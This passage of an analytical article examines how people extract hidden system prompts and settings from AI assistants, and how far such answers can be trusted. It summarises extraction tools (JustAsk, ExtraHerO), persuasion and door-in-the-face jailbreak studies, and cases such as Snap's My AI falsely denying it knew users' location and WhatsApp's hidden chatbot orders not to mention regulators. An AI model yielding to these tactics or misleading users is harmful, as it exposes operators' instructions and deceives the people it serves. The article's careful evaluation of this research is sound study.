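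This experiment is the best direct evidence that adaptation matters more than repetition, though it is small. Zero wins in 36 contests is compatible with a true win rate of up to about 10% per contest, or up to 0.7% per try. At that rate, a person who kept trying could still succeed. The attackers also had feedback from the scoring program, whereas the router customer would have to judge from the replies alone whether an attempt was getting closer.

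In the same study, a defender's memory of earlier attempts seemed to do little to protect a secret. Jain and colleagues tested an Opus 4.6 attacker, with the same instructions, against defenders that started afresh on each try and defenders that kept the whole conversation. Across three tasks, the attacker won 31 of 54 contests against defenders without memory and 17 of 54 against defenders with it. But a task about summarising meetings accounted for 12 of the 14 wins lost. On the password task, the attacker's wins fell only from 13 of 18 to 11 of 18.

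Models also differed widely in how well they protected the password. When Opus 4.6 attacked each model in 60 contests, Opus 4.6 itself leaked the password in 38, GPT-5.4 in 14 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12. In a separate task, which asked a customer service assistant for its internal instructions, each of the three models leaked protected text in 1 contest out of 15. These 2026 tests suggest that newer models remain vulnerable. The results also depended heavily on the task, since Opus 4.6 did worst at protecting the password but no worse than the others at protecting its instructions.

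Research on jailbreaks shows a similar pattern, with one exception. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that a fixed set of disguises for harmful requests succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5, in about 50,000 attempts on each. Attacks that revised their requests did best on both models. But on the later Fable 5.1, a single persuasive request with no feedback came within a percentage point of the success rate of a full search.

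Adaptive questions can also be harder to notice. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points out that a questioner can spread the attempt over several messages that each look harmless.

### How JustAsk chooses its next request

Zheng and colleagues built a program called JustAsk to automate this kind of questioning. The idea came from their experiment with Claude Code, whose helper agents at first refused the request that the main agent had answered. The helper agents disclosed their prompts only after the researchers told Claude Code to use tactics designed to extract them.

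The program is a coding agent with 28 strategies that the researchers wrote in advance. Fourteen are single requests. Some change the form of the question, for instance by asking for a particular format, and others apply pressure, for instance by claiming authority. The other fourteen spread requests over several turns, such as by starting with a small request and building up. On each try, the agent chooses a strategy, writes a request to suit the target, reads the reply, scores it and updates that strategy's record.

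The questioner doesn't have the hidden text to compare results against, so JustAsk checks whether the results agree with each other. It measures agreement by semantic similarity, a score computed from numerical representations of two texts, which is near 1 when they have the same meaning. An extraction counts as successful if the average similarity, between repeats of one strategy and between different strategies, is at least 0.7. This doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model can also be consistent about something it has made up.

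To choose a strategy, JustAsk uses a rule called the upper confidence bound. It comes from the study of bandit problems, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many coins on the others. Each strategy gets a score:

score = r + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

Here r is the strategy's success rate so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, N is the total number of tries with all strategies, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant c sets the weight given to uncertainty, and Zheng and colleagues use √2. The agent picks the strategy with the highest score. The second term raises the scores of strategies with few tries, since a couple of failures are not enough to judge them.

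Suppose the agent has tried only two strategies, for a total of 12 tries:

| Strategy | Tries | Successes | Success rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a translation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Claiming authority | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The agent asks for a translation next, even though that has never worked and claiming authority has worked twice. Each further failure reduces translation's bonus. If translation keeps failing, the agent tries it five more times. By then translation's score has dropped to 0.90, so the agent switches to claiming authority, which now scores 0.95.

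This rule may have little effect in practice. In the published pseudocode, every strategy starts with zero tries, which makes its bonus infinite, so the usual convention is to try every strategy once before repeating any. JustAsk has 28 strategies but a budget of only 20 tries per model, so it would run out of tries before the success rates affected its choices. The actual runs evidently didn't follow the rule this strictly, since the logs include cases where the agent returned to strategies that had already worked. The agent also reasons about the target before choosing a strategy, which may account for much of the adaptation.

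### What JustAsk obtained from 41 models

Zheng and colleagues ran JustAsk on 41 models released between December 2024 and January 2026, and it met their standard for success on every one. The models differed in how many turns it took:

| Type of model | Models | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, available only through the vendor's service | 12 | 4.8 |
| Open-weight, available to download | 23 | 2.4 |
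| Community fine-tunes (open models that others have trained further) | 6 | 1.3 |

Thirty-three of the 41 models, or 80%, described their own instructions after one direct request. The other eight needed several turns. They included GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large and Microsoft's small Phi-4 model. Closed models were harder to get instructions from on average, but eight of the twelve did so after a single request.

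GPT-5.2-Codex held out for 11 turns. The agent spent the first three posing as a researcher, the next three asking about particular kinds of rules, and the rest asking for a complete template, supposedly as a fictional example. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that one of the tactics, a request presented as a compliance matter, was manipulative. It still gave a fairly full account of its guidelines in a later five-turn conversation that began with small requests.

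The 100% success rate is less alarming than it sounds because most of the models disclosed little. Only one, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, produced the actual text of its instructions. About 29% gave a detailed account with specific rules, and the remaining 68% gave little more than their identity and general principles about being helpful and avoiding harm, which many vendors publish themselves. The more relevant finding for the router maker is that so many models started talking about their instructions after one polite question.

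### Adaptive questioning against fixed lists

The obvious alternative to JustAsk is a list of requests that have worked before. Zheng and colleagues compared it with Raccoon, a collection of handwritten extraction requests from 2024, by placing a known system prompt of 1,168 tokens in four models and allowing three tries. They then tested five finished products with a budget of 15 tries for JustAsk. The scores are for semantic similarity to the reference text:

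| Target | Raccoon's fixed list | JustAsk |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Gemini CLI | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Codex CLI | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Cursor Agent CLI | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Copilot CLI | 0.46 | 0.67 |

Raccoon's fixed list of requests does much worse as targets get harder, while JustAsk hardly changes, as Zheng and colleagues emphasise. But the list did far better on the two easiest models, and its average over the first four targets is higher (0.84 against 0.76). JustAsk did better on most of the five finished products. The firmest scores are those for Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, because they can be checked against public source code, and each method did better on one of them. Using both methods is sensible, since adding Raccoon's requests to JustAsk's menu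 produced results at least as good as the list's on all five products.

They also tested how much of JustAsk's performance comes from adaptation, using Claude Sonnet 4. Each figure is the best similarity score within the given number of tries:

| Method | 3 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, repeated | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Strategies chosen at random | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
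| Strategies chosen by JustAsk | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Repeating the plain request did not improve results, but it was still the best method for someone with only three tries. With ten tries, random choice did almost as well as JustAsk, so most of the improvement seems to come from variety, while adaptation mainly reduces the number of tries needed. The differences are small enough that a few more runs could change the methods' ranking.

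A further test compared the full program with the same agent without the menu of strategies on six models, with three runs per model to gauge how much scores vary between runs. The full program did better on five models and worse on Mistral Large. Two of the six are newer than any of the 41 models in the main test. The average score on Kimi K2.5 was 0.75 with the menu and 0.71 without it, and on MiniMax M2.7 it was 0.68 with the menu and 0.60 without it. Both gains are smaller than the typical variation between runs, so these results don't establish that the menu helps on newer models. Both models disclosed a substantial part of the prompt with or without it.

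Fixed requests also become less effective as system prompts get longer. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried extraction on 150 prompts of about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens. A basic attack recovered less as prompts gained tool descriptions, reasoning steps and safety rules, and when software removed everything except the model's final answer.

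Their own method, ExtraHerO, starts with a template of what a system prompt usually contains. After each reply, it identifies which parts are still missing and writes the next question to fill the gap. If its draft of the prompt keeps gaining new words while the gaps stay the same, it restarts with a different approach, because this suggests the model is inventing material. ExtraHerO recovered 31% of the important terms in the prompts on average, compared with 20% for the best of five earlier methods. One of those, which asks the model to continue from a typical opening line, scored higher on exact wording.

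Li and colleagues devised the measure of important terms themselves, which may slightly favour their method. They ran their tests on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. The effect of longer prompts is more likely to apply to them, since a long prompt contains more to recover.

### Persuasion and the order of requests

Several of JustAsk's strategies come from research on how people persuade each other. The best-known test of these ideas on a language model is *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers tried seven principles of persuasion, including authority and commitment, on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated drug. The model complied in 72.0% of conversations that used one of the principles and in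 33.3% of those that didn't.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Researchers used persuasion techniques to manipulate ChatGPT into breaking its own rules*, describes an experiment with 28,000 conversations. Claiming that a well-known AI expert had vouched for the request raised compliance with a request about lidocaine from 5% to 95%. Getting agreement to something small first, a technique called commitment, also raised compliance. After the model had given a mild insult, it gave a harsher one every time, compared with 19% of the time without that step. The techniques worked less well on the larger GPT-4o.

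The experiment measured how often a small, now old model complied with objectionable requests. The model had no secret to protect, so the results are not direct evidence about leaks. Meincke and colleagues now describe the experiment as preliminary. Their larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), covers 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Average compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%, a clear increase but a much smaller one than in 2025.

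Jordan's August 2026 experiment comes closer to showing what happens after a refusal. It tests the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, gets a refusal and then asks for less. This is also one of JustAsk's fourteen multi-turn patterns. Jordan wrote 60 questions asking for negative opinions about real institutions, such as which one best fits an allegation. Each question had an exaggerated version that models would refuse. Nine models then received the smaller question either on its own or after refusing the larger one.

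Refusing the larger request made some models more likely to answer the next question and others less likely. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 also became more compliant. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%, and the rates for GPT-5.6 sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 each fell by about 16 points, so a questioner would do better to ask these three models in a new chat. The other two models showed no clear change.

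Starting with a neutral question on the same subject didn't help Jordan either. The models answered it, but all nine then complied less often with the next question than when that question came first. JustAsk, by contrast, got past Perplexity Sonar Pro's refusals by starting with unrelated tasks. The two experiments used different models and asked for different things, so neither result can be safely generalized.

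This experiment also measured compliance rather than leaks, and the gains disappeared when Jordan tested refusals from public test sets. None of the six models in that test became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5 answered 13 points less often than when asked directly. Most of those prompts asked for something the user could act on, such as instructions or code, as does the router customer who wants the steps for switching on the diagnostic mode.

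## How to tell a real setting from an invented one

On the fortieth attempt, the router maker's assistant finally says that holding the reset button for 13 seconds starts the diagnostic mode and brings up a page of connection logs. This could be wrong, even though the answer is specific and confident. The assistant may have copied it from the staff note, learned it in training from forum posts about an older router, or invented it, and the reply would look much the same in each case.

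The customer could settle the matter by checking the disclosed version against the ground truth, which is the real hidden text or setting. But anyone who had the staff note would not need to question the assistant, so most questioners rely on substitutes, such as asking again and seeing whether the answers agree.

### Why a model's account of itself is weak evidence

A model can't reliably look up its own configuration. It describes its settings the same way it generates any other reply, drawing on the relevant text if it is in the context and on training if it isn't. A question about a hidden setting also implies that one exists, and a model trained on many manuals can easily write a plausible description of one.

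A model can be wrong even about text in its context. In 2023 the messaging app Snapchat released My AI, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. Kahn and Robison (2023), in *Snap’s ‘My AI’ chatbot tells users it doesn’t know their location*, report that David An, a software developer and student, obtained its system prompt by prompt injection. The prompt included the user's city and local time, and an instruction not to mention the location unless it was particularly relevant. Yet whenever An asked My AI whether it knew his location, it said it had no access to that information. Another user posted screenshots in which My AI denied knowing the user's location and then gave the exact location of the nearest McDonald's.

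Kahn and Robison write that Snap, which makes the app, seems to have instructed My AI to deny having the location. The line they quote only restricts when My AI may mention the location, so the model may have produced the false denial without being told to. Snap's explanation was that the chatbot could occasionally give incorrect answers.

The restaurant reply was better evidence than the denial, because My AI could hardly have found the nearest branch without knowing roughly where the user was. Snap also disclosed in its public description of My AI that the bot had city-level location data. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told the reporters that questioning a bot "does not replace the need to carefully read privacy statements".

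### How often current models guess

My AI is an old case, and models have improved a great deal since, but some of the best ones still often guess when they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, measures this with a large set of factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either got wrong or declined to answer.

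| Model | Date of result | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |

The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The Claude and GPT models ran at maximum effort.

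These rates cover only the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate doesn't mean that it gets more than half of all questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, answered 58% of questions correctly. Its rate of 11% applies to the other 42%, so it gave wrong answers to fewer than 5% of all questions. But if the router assistant has no information about a diagnostic mode, a question about that mode falls into the group that the rate describes.

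The test covers general knowledge, and a model could well behave differently when asked about its own settings. The figures also go out of date quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The router customer probably doesn't know which model the assistant runs on, so they can't look up its rate.

### What persistence does to the evidence

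Persistence can bring out a real setting, but it also gives the assistant more chances to invent one. Suppose the customer starts out thinking there is a one in four chance that the router has a diagnostic mode. If it does, the assistant describes it on 5% of attempts. If it doesn't, the assistant invents one on 2% of attempts. The customer keeps asking, up to some limit, and stops at the first description:

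| Most attempts the customer will make | Chance of a description if the mode is real | Chance of a description if it isn't | Chance that the mode is real, given a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 45% |
| 50 | 92% | 64% | 33% |
| 200 | Nearly 100% | 98% | 25% |

A customer who is prepared to ask 200 times will almost certainly get a description whether or not the setting exists, so getting one doesn't change the odds from about one in four.

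The customer can avoid this by continuing to ask after the first description and counting every attempt. If the assistant described the mode on 10 attempts out of 200, the chance that the mode is real would rise to about 90%, because invention alone would produce only about four descriptions. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the customer knows how often the assistant invents things, which the customer can estimate by asking about modes that don't exist.

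### How JustAsk checks what it extracts

JustAsk has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because nearly all of the 41 models that Zheng and colleagues tested in January 2026 had no published prompt for comparison. It instead judges success by agreement, requiring an average similarity of at least 0.7 within and between strategies.

Zheng and colleagues set that threshold after looking at the scores of successful and failed attempts. The success rate depends heavily on it:

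| Threshold | Models that pass | Share of the 41 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 41 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 37 | 90% |
| 0.80 | 30 | 73% |
| 0.85 | 19 | 46% |

The researchers give several reasons to think that agreement indicates accuracy. One is that the text JustAsk obtained from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the system prompt xAI had published for Grok. The extracted text included the tags around the policy section and details of a paid subscription, which a model would be unlikely to guess. This is good evidence that the extraction was genuine, though only for one model. Because the prompt was already public, Grok might also have learned some of it in training.

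They also ran extractions on models with known prompts and measured how much each model's replies agreed with each other and how similar they were to the real prompt. Replies that agreed more tended to be closer to the real prompt. The correlation between the two scores was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

That correlation is strong, but it doesn't show that the two scores are equal or that 0.7 is the right threshold. More seriously, every test had a real prompt to find, so the tests can't show how well a model's replies agree when it has no hidden prompt and is only describing itself in general terms.

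Another set of controlled tests used four models with known prompts and no instructions to keep them secret. The extracted text's similarity to the real prompt was 0.60 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.70 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.78 for GPT-5.2 and 0.79 for Grok 4.1 Fast. In the main test, the agreement among Opus 4.5's replies was 0.87. The prompts were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that agreement among replies can make an extraction look more accurate than it is.

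Even the scores in the controlled tests may be too high. The researchers built the known prompts partly from the models' earlier accounts of their identity and guidelines, so a model could ignore the prompt, describe itself as it usually does, and still score well. Asking the same questions with an empty system prompt would have shown how much of each score came from these usual descriptions.

A secret that the model can't guess makes a better test. Zheng and colleagues tried putting access keys and similar values in the prompts, but gave up on this design because the values "proved impractical to extract" and rarely appear in real system prompts. That is discouraging for the router customer, who wants an exact number of seconds rather than a general description of how the assistant behaves.

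### What the 100% success rate means

The 68% of models that gave only generic descriptions could pass easily, because most assistants would describe themselves in much the same way each time. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an unnamed "Model X" twice describes itself as aiming to be helpful, harmless and honest and as declining harmful or illegal requests. The two descriptions have a similarity of 0.89, which the researchers count as a high-confidence success. Grok's match with its published prompt also scored 0.89.

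A model can also pass while getting basic facts about itself wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one, whatever strategy the agent used. A vendor is unlikely to put a competitor's name in its own system prompt, so these answers almost certainly came from training. Zheng and colleagues think the models learned from text that other companies' models produced.

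The agreement score didn't catch these errors. Step3, made by StepFun, still passed with 0.77, although its answers named DeepSeek, OpenAI or StepFun as its maker, depending on the strategy. Arcee's Trinity Mini, whose answers named OpenAI and DeepSeek, scored 0.876, slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.5. A wrong name has little effect on the similarity of two long descriptions that otherwise match, and no effect if the same wrong name appears in both.

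The records are also inconsistent. The results table has both agreement scores for all 41 models, but according to its caption, Zheng and colleagues recorded agreement within a strategy for only two models and agreement between strategies for 32. The log for MiniMax M2.1 shows a single attempt with no further validation, yet the table includes both scores for that model. They also write that 91% of the extracted prompts contain explicit rules about priorities, as published research on system prompts would predict. But in their table, only 12 of the 41 models are marked as having such rules. Even if all five Claude Code agents had them, the total would be 17 of 46, or 37%.

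It isn't clear that most of the models had a hidden prompt. The researchers reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models. A developer who connects this way normally supplies the system prompt. If the developer leaves it out, the only hidden text is whatever the vendor or hosting company adds, which may be nothing. This is a particular concern for the 29 open-weight models and community fine-tunes, since a hosting company can run them without adding instructions.

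Zheng and colleagues suggest that most models paraphrased their instructions because their developers had trained them to describe their behaviour rather than quote the text. Having no text to quote would explain the paraphrasing equally well. According to the log for Claude Opus 4.5, the model shared its principles but "denied verbatim document" and questioned how reliable its introspection was. If the denial meant that no such document existed, it may well have been true, though the attempt was logged as only a partial success.

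The researchers acknowledge that for models without a published prompt, the score measures agreement, not accuracy. The main test therefore shows that 41 models described themselves fairly consistently, and that one of those descriptions matches a real prompt. The results for Claude Code and other finished products are more convincing because those products do have system prompts.

### Checking the diagnostic mode

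The router customer can run a better test than JustAsk's main one because they can check answers against the router itself. But pressing buttons at random could wipe the router's settings, so it makes sense to start with checks that only involve asking and reading.

The customer should first write down exactly what the assistant said: there is a diagnostic mode, it starts after 13 seconds, and it displays connection logs. Otherwise it is easy to count a vaguely similar answer as a match later. The customer should also write down the 39 failed attempts.

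The next step is to ask again in fresh sessions. In the old conversation, the assistant's first answer is still in the context, so the assistant may repeat it. If the assistant remembers things between chats, the customer should turn memory off or sign out.

The question should be neutral, meaning it doesn't contain the answer. The customer could ask what the reset button does when held for different lengths of time, without mentioning diagnostics or 13 seconds. Marvin von Hagen's request to Bing Chat was not neutral because it included the codename Sydney.

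Suppose the customer asks this in ten fresh sessions, and the assistant mentions a diagnostic mode in seven of them, giving 13 seconds each time. This agreement is strong evidence of a real setting only if the assistant would be unlikely to say 13 without the note. If it had said ten seconds, the agreement would be much weaker evidence, because ten is a common figure in router manuals.

Suppose that an assistant with the note gives the correct number 95% of the time, while an assistant without it says ten seconds 60% of the time and 13 seconds 2% of the time. If the setting is ten seconds, that answer is only 1.6 times as likely with the note as without it (95 ÷ 60). If the setting is 13 seconds, that answer is nearly 48 times as likely (95 ÷ 2). The customer can't multiply these ratios across the seven sessions, because all seven used the same model. If the model learned a wrong figure of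 13 seconds in training, it would repeat the mistake in every session.

The customer also needs a control, such as the invented "harbour mode". This time the customer asks about each mode by name, in ten fresh sessions per mode, keeping the wording otherwise the same. Some possible results are:

| Sessions describing the diagnostic mode | Sessions describing the harbour mode | What the customer can conclude |
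|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | The assistant probably has some information about the diagnostic mode |
| 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | The assistant describes almost anything it is asked about |
| 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | The assistant may lack the information or be withholding it |

Even if the assistant invents no descriptions in ten control sessions, the true rate of invention could still be as high as about 26%. Several made-up names are better than one, and they should sound as plausible as the real name, since an odd name may be easier for a model to reject. The customer should also ask how to start each invented mode. If the assistant says 13 seconds for those as well, the model is just repeating that number whether or not the mode exists.

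After that, the customer can check the answer against the manual, the support site, the release notes for the router's software and owners' forums. If the current manual describes the mode, it is real but not undocumented. If the only mention is a forum post about an older router, the assistant may have learned of it there, and the new router may not have the mode. Finding nothing doesn't help much, because neither an undocumented setting nor an invented one would appear in the manual.

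Asking another chatbot whether the discovery is genuine does not verify it. *ChatGPT Keeps Telling People 404 Media Can Solve Their Tech Support Problems* (Koebler, 2026) reports that 404 Media, a technology news site, received dozens of AI-generated tips over a few months. Many senders had ordinary problems, such as a banned Instagram account, that ChatGPT had told them were newsworthy. When the site began asking senders how they had found it, all said a chatbot had recommended it.

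The last check is to try the setting on a router the customer owns. Holding the reset button long enough erases the settings on many routers, so the customer should save a copy of them first or, better, use a spare router that isn't connected to the internet. The customer holds the button for 13 seconds and looks for the logs, then tries a shorter and a longer time for comparison. If the logs appear only at 13 seconds, the mode is real and the number is right. This doesn't prove the staff note leaked, because the assistant could have learned the fact from a forum. If the logs don't appear, the claim is wrong for this router and its current software, though it could be true of another model or an earlier version.

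Settings on the vendor's own servers, such as a guardrail's list of blocked terms, are harder to check because the customer has no equipment to test. The customer can still test whether the assistant behaves as it would if the claim were true, as Snapchat users did when they asked My AI for a nearby restaurant. Beyond that, only the vendor can confirm the setting, as Microsoft did for Bing Chat's prompt, Anthropic for the document behind Claude Opus 4.5 and Perplexity for its quantised model.

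## How questioning differs from reverse engineering

When the router customer holds down the reset button for 13 seconds, they stop questioning the assistant and start examining the router. This is a small example of reverse engineering, which means examining something in the product itself, such as its code, files or signals, to work out how its maker built it.

An engineer could find out much more. Many router makers let owners download updates to the router's internal software as files. The engineer could unpack such a file, find the part that responds to the reset button and decompile it, which means turning the processor's instructions back into readable code. If the code does something different after 5, 13 and 30 seconds, the engineer finds all three functions, even without suspecting that any of them exists. One might be the second diagnostic mode that the staff notes don't describe.

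But the engineer would not find the staff note, the system prompt or the guardrail's list of blocked terms, because they are all on the company's servers. Someone questioning the assistant can learn what the note says because the assistant's search tool can retrieve it.

### Evidence from a reply and evidence from a file

| | Questioning | Reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The ability to send messages and read replies | A copy of the product or its files, or a way to measure its signals |
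| Skill | Little to start with, more to check the answers | Anything from viewing a web page's source code to months of specialist work |
| What the investigator observes | The model's account of a setting | The setting itself, or its physical effects |
| Repeatability | Replies vary, and the vendor can change the assistant at any time | The same file has the same contents every time |
| Completeness | The investigator can't tell what is missing | The search can be complete for the files examined |
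| Strength of proof | Weak without an outside check | Strong on what the product contains, weaker on how it behaves |

Repeatability matters most when someone else wants to check a finding. Anyone with the same version of the router's update file can open it and find the same code, even years later. Someone who repeats the questions to an assistant may get a different reply, or find that the vendor has since changed the assistant. Kevin Liu's original request to Bing Chat stopped working within a week.

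Reverse engineering can also show that something is absent. If the engineer follows every path in the code for the reset button and finds three functions, the button has no fourth function in that version of the software. Questioning can't rule out a hidden setting, because an assistant could have one and not mention it in any of 200 sessions.

Reverse engineers make mistakes too. Software often contains leftover code that never runs, so the maker may have abandoned a diagnostic mode that still appears in the update file. Some products fetch settings from a server after they start, and the file won't contain those. The engineer may also misread the code. Pressing the button tests the engineer's reading as well as it tests the assistant's reply.

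### Claude Code, questioned and decompiled

Outsiders have examined Claude Code by both questioning and reverse engineering. Most assistants' prompts stay on a server, but Claude Code runs on the user's computer, and Anthropic has distributed it through npm, a public library of JavaScript software. The package contains its prompts. Piebald AI decompiled the package and published the prompts, which let Zheng and colleagues compare them with the text that JustAsk had obtained by questioning.

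The researchers compared two versions of the prompt for Explore, the helper agent that looks through a user's files, and found a semantic similarity of 0.94. The wording differed, but both versions banned creating, changing or deleting files. Both versions of the prompt for Plan, another helper agent, contained the same four-step process, and the limits on the tools that the agents could use also matched.

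This is good evidence that the elicited text was genuine. A model might guess that an agent for exploring files should not change them, but it is less likely to invent the same four steps in the same order. But Claude Code can read files on the computer where it runs, so a strict test would also have to rule out the possibility that it read the prompts in its own package.

The score of 0.94 covers only a small part of what the researchers obtained. Their introduction gives 6,973 tokens as the length of the main agent's prompt, but that is the total for all five agents in their detailed table:

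| Agent | Tokens obtained | Agreement between replies |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose helper | 2,181 | 0.94 |
| Command-running helper | 2,008 | 0.93 |
| Main agent | 1,707 | 0.95 |
| Plan | 638 | 0.91 |
| Explore | 439 | 0.90 |

Explore's prompt was the shortest of the five, at 6% of the total. The main agent's security policy and the detailed rules on version control were in other prompts. The high agreement scores for those prompts are encouraging, but they can't replace a comparison with the package.

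The Explore result was also better than JustAsk's scores on Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, and far better than Claude Opus 4.5's score in the controlled tests, even though the same model ran Claude Code. A short prompt of mostly concrete rules may be easier to recover.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that questioning recovers the same meaning as complex reverse engineering. That seems right for the Explore prompt, but they know it only because somebody had decompiled the package.

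A paraphrase with the right overall meaning can still omit a rule without leaving a visible gap, merge two rules into one, or turn a firm prohibition into a preference. A similarity score may not reflect these errors, just as it didn't reflect the wrong developer names. If the assistant's version of the staff note gave ten seconds and the real note gave 13, the two would probably still score close to 1, and the customer would have the wrong number. The decompiled text shows the exact wording, at least for the version of the package that somebody decompiled. It is weaker evidence of what the model received in a given session, since a program can contain text that it uses only under certain conditions.

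### Hidden instructions in WhatsApp's help pages

In October 2026, Redact, a company that sells software for deleting personal data, found a chatbot's instructions without questioning any chatbot. The instructions were in the source code of WhatsApp's help pages, which is the text that a browser receives from a website and turns into the page on the screen. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, explains that browsers received the instructions but never displayed them. They were near an element whose name included "LLM", the usual abbreviation for large language model.

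*WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) gives Redact's own account. Redact noticed the text on 8 October, then read all 545 pages that the help centre linked to and saved a copy of each. It counted 102 hidden blocks on 80 of the pages. Most were routine, such as explanations of words that people mix up. One protected users by ruling out any suggestion that they enter a false age.

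Two of the blocks drew most of the attention. One covered users who couldn't delete their account because they had lost their phone or number, since WhatsApp allows deletion only from inside the app on the user's main phone. It repeated the public advice that WhatsApp eventually deletes inactive accounts, and added an instruction not to recommend "any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority". The other block applied once a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court. It instructed the chatbot not to cite privacy laws, even if the user brought them up.

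WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe says that users have the right to complain to a regulator, as The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) notes. The hidden text therefore conflicted with the policy on a point that mattered to users who could no longer delete their accounts.

WhatsApp told WIRED that the instructions were for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug, which it had fixed. According to Saltman, a spokesperson also told WIRED that the company wanted its support chatbots to give good advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". That explains the second block fairly well but the first less well, since mentioning that a regulator exists is arguably not legal advice.

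The exact wording mattered here. If someone had asked the chatbot about its rules, it might have replied that it doesn't give legal advice. That would have been a reasonable paraphrase of the second block, but it would have left out the instruction about regulators.

The evidence is also easy to check. All 102 blocks disappeared between 15 and 18 October, but the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages, has the account deletion page with the hidden text on 9 October and without it on 18 October. WhatsApp confirmed to WIRED what the text was for. Redact needed little technical skill to find it, because any browser can display a page's source code, but did need the patience to read 545 pages.

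Redact found a set of instructions, but The Hacker News notes that nobody knows whether the chatbot followed them. Questioning could have helped test this: a tester could have described a lost phone in a series of fresh sessions, asked what options remained and counted how often the chatbot mentioned a regulator. A count of zero would not have proved that an instruction existed, since a support chatbot might leave regulators out anyway. Combined with the hidden text, it would have been good evidence that the instruction worked.

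The text has disappeared from the help pages, but this doesn't show that WhatsApp withdrew the instructions. The company said the bug was that they had appeared in those pages, so the chatbot may still receive them another way.

### Timing measurements and a washing machine

Some investigations share features of both methods. Villa and colleagues worked out DALL·E's hidden filters from its response times. Like questioners, they had only black-box access and sent ordinary prompts. But as in reverse engineering, they relied on a physical signal, the delay, which is useful evidence whether or not the system describes itself accurately. Their method would have missed any filter too fast to affect the delay.

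Another borderline case is using an AI assistant to reverse engineer something else. A possible example is a widely shared story from October 2026 about a washing machine. *Máquina da Samsung ficou "burra", mas usuário conserta seu cérebro com IA* (Bertonzin, 2026), an article on the Brazilian technology site Canaltech, describes the owner of a Samsung WW10H9400EW, a model launched in 2014. The machine's remote control features stopped working after Samsung ended support for them. With Claude's help, the owner took about two hours to produce software that connected the machine to SmartThings, Samsung's app for household devices.

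An Arabic-language report by المنشاوي (2026), *مستخدم يعيد ربط غسالة سامسونج بالإنترنت بمساعدة الذكاء الاصطناعي*, adds that the dryer could again adjust its settings automatically after a wash, and passes on a warning that such fixes can create security holes. It does not explain how Claude and the owner worked out how to communicate with the machine, so it is unclear whether they reverse engineered it. Recording the machine's network traffic and working out what each message meant would be reverse engineering, while following someone else's published description would be ordinary programming.

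Claude had no staff notes about the washing machine in its context, so the owner was not eliciting a secret that Samsung had given it. Claude may have known something about similar machines from training, and it may have made wrong guesses along the way, but the machine's response tested each guess. A router customer could do the same by giving the update file to a general-purpose assistant and asking what the reset button does. The customer would still be asking questions, but about a file that both of them could examine, so another person could check the answer against the code.

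This use of AI narrows the difference in skill, because someone who can't read decompiled code can now ask an AI to explain it. Like any other reply, the explanation can include confabulated details, and a customer who can't read the code will have to test the router to check them.

### Terms of use

No body of law deals specifically with questioning an AI assistant, so courts have to apply the laws on contracts, trade secrets, unauthorised computer access and copy protection. These laws often treat the router's software differently from the assistant on the maker's website.

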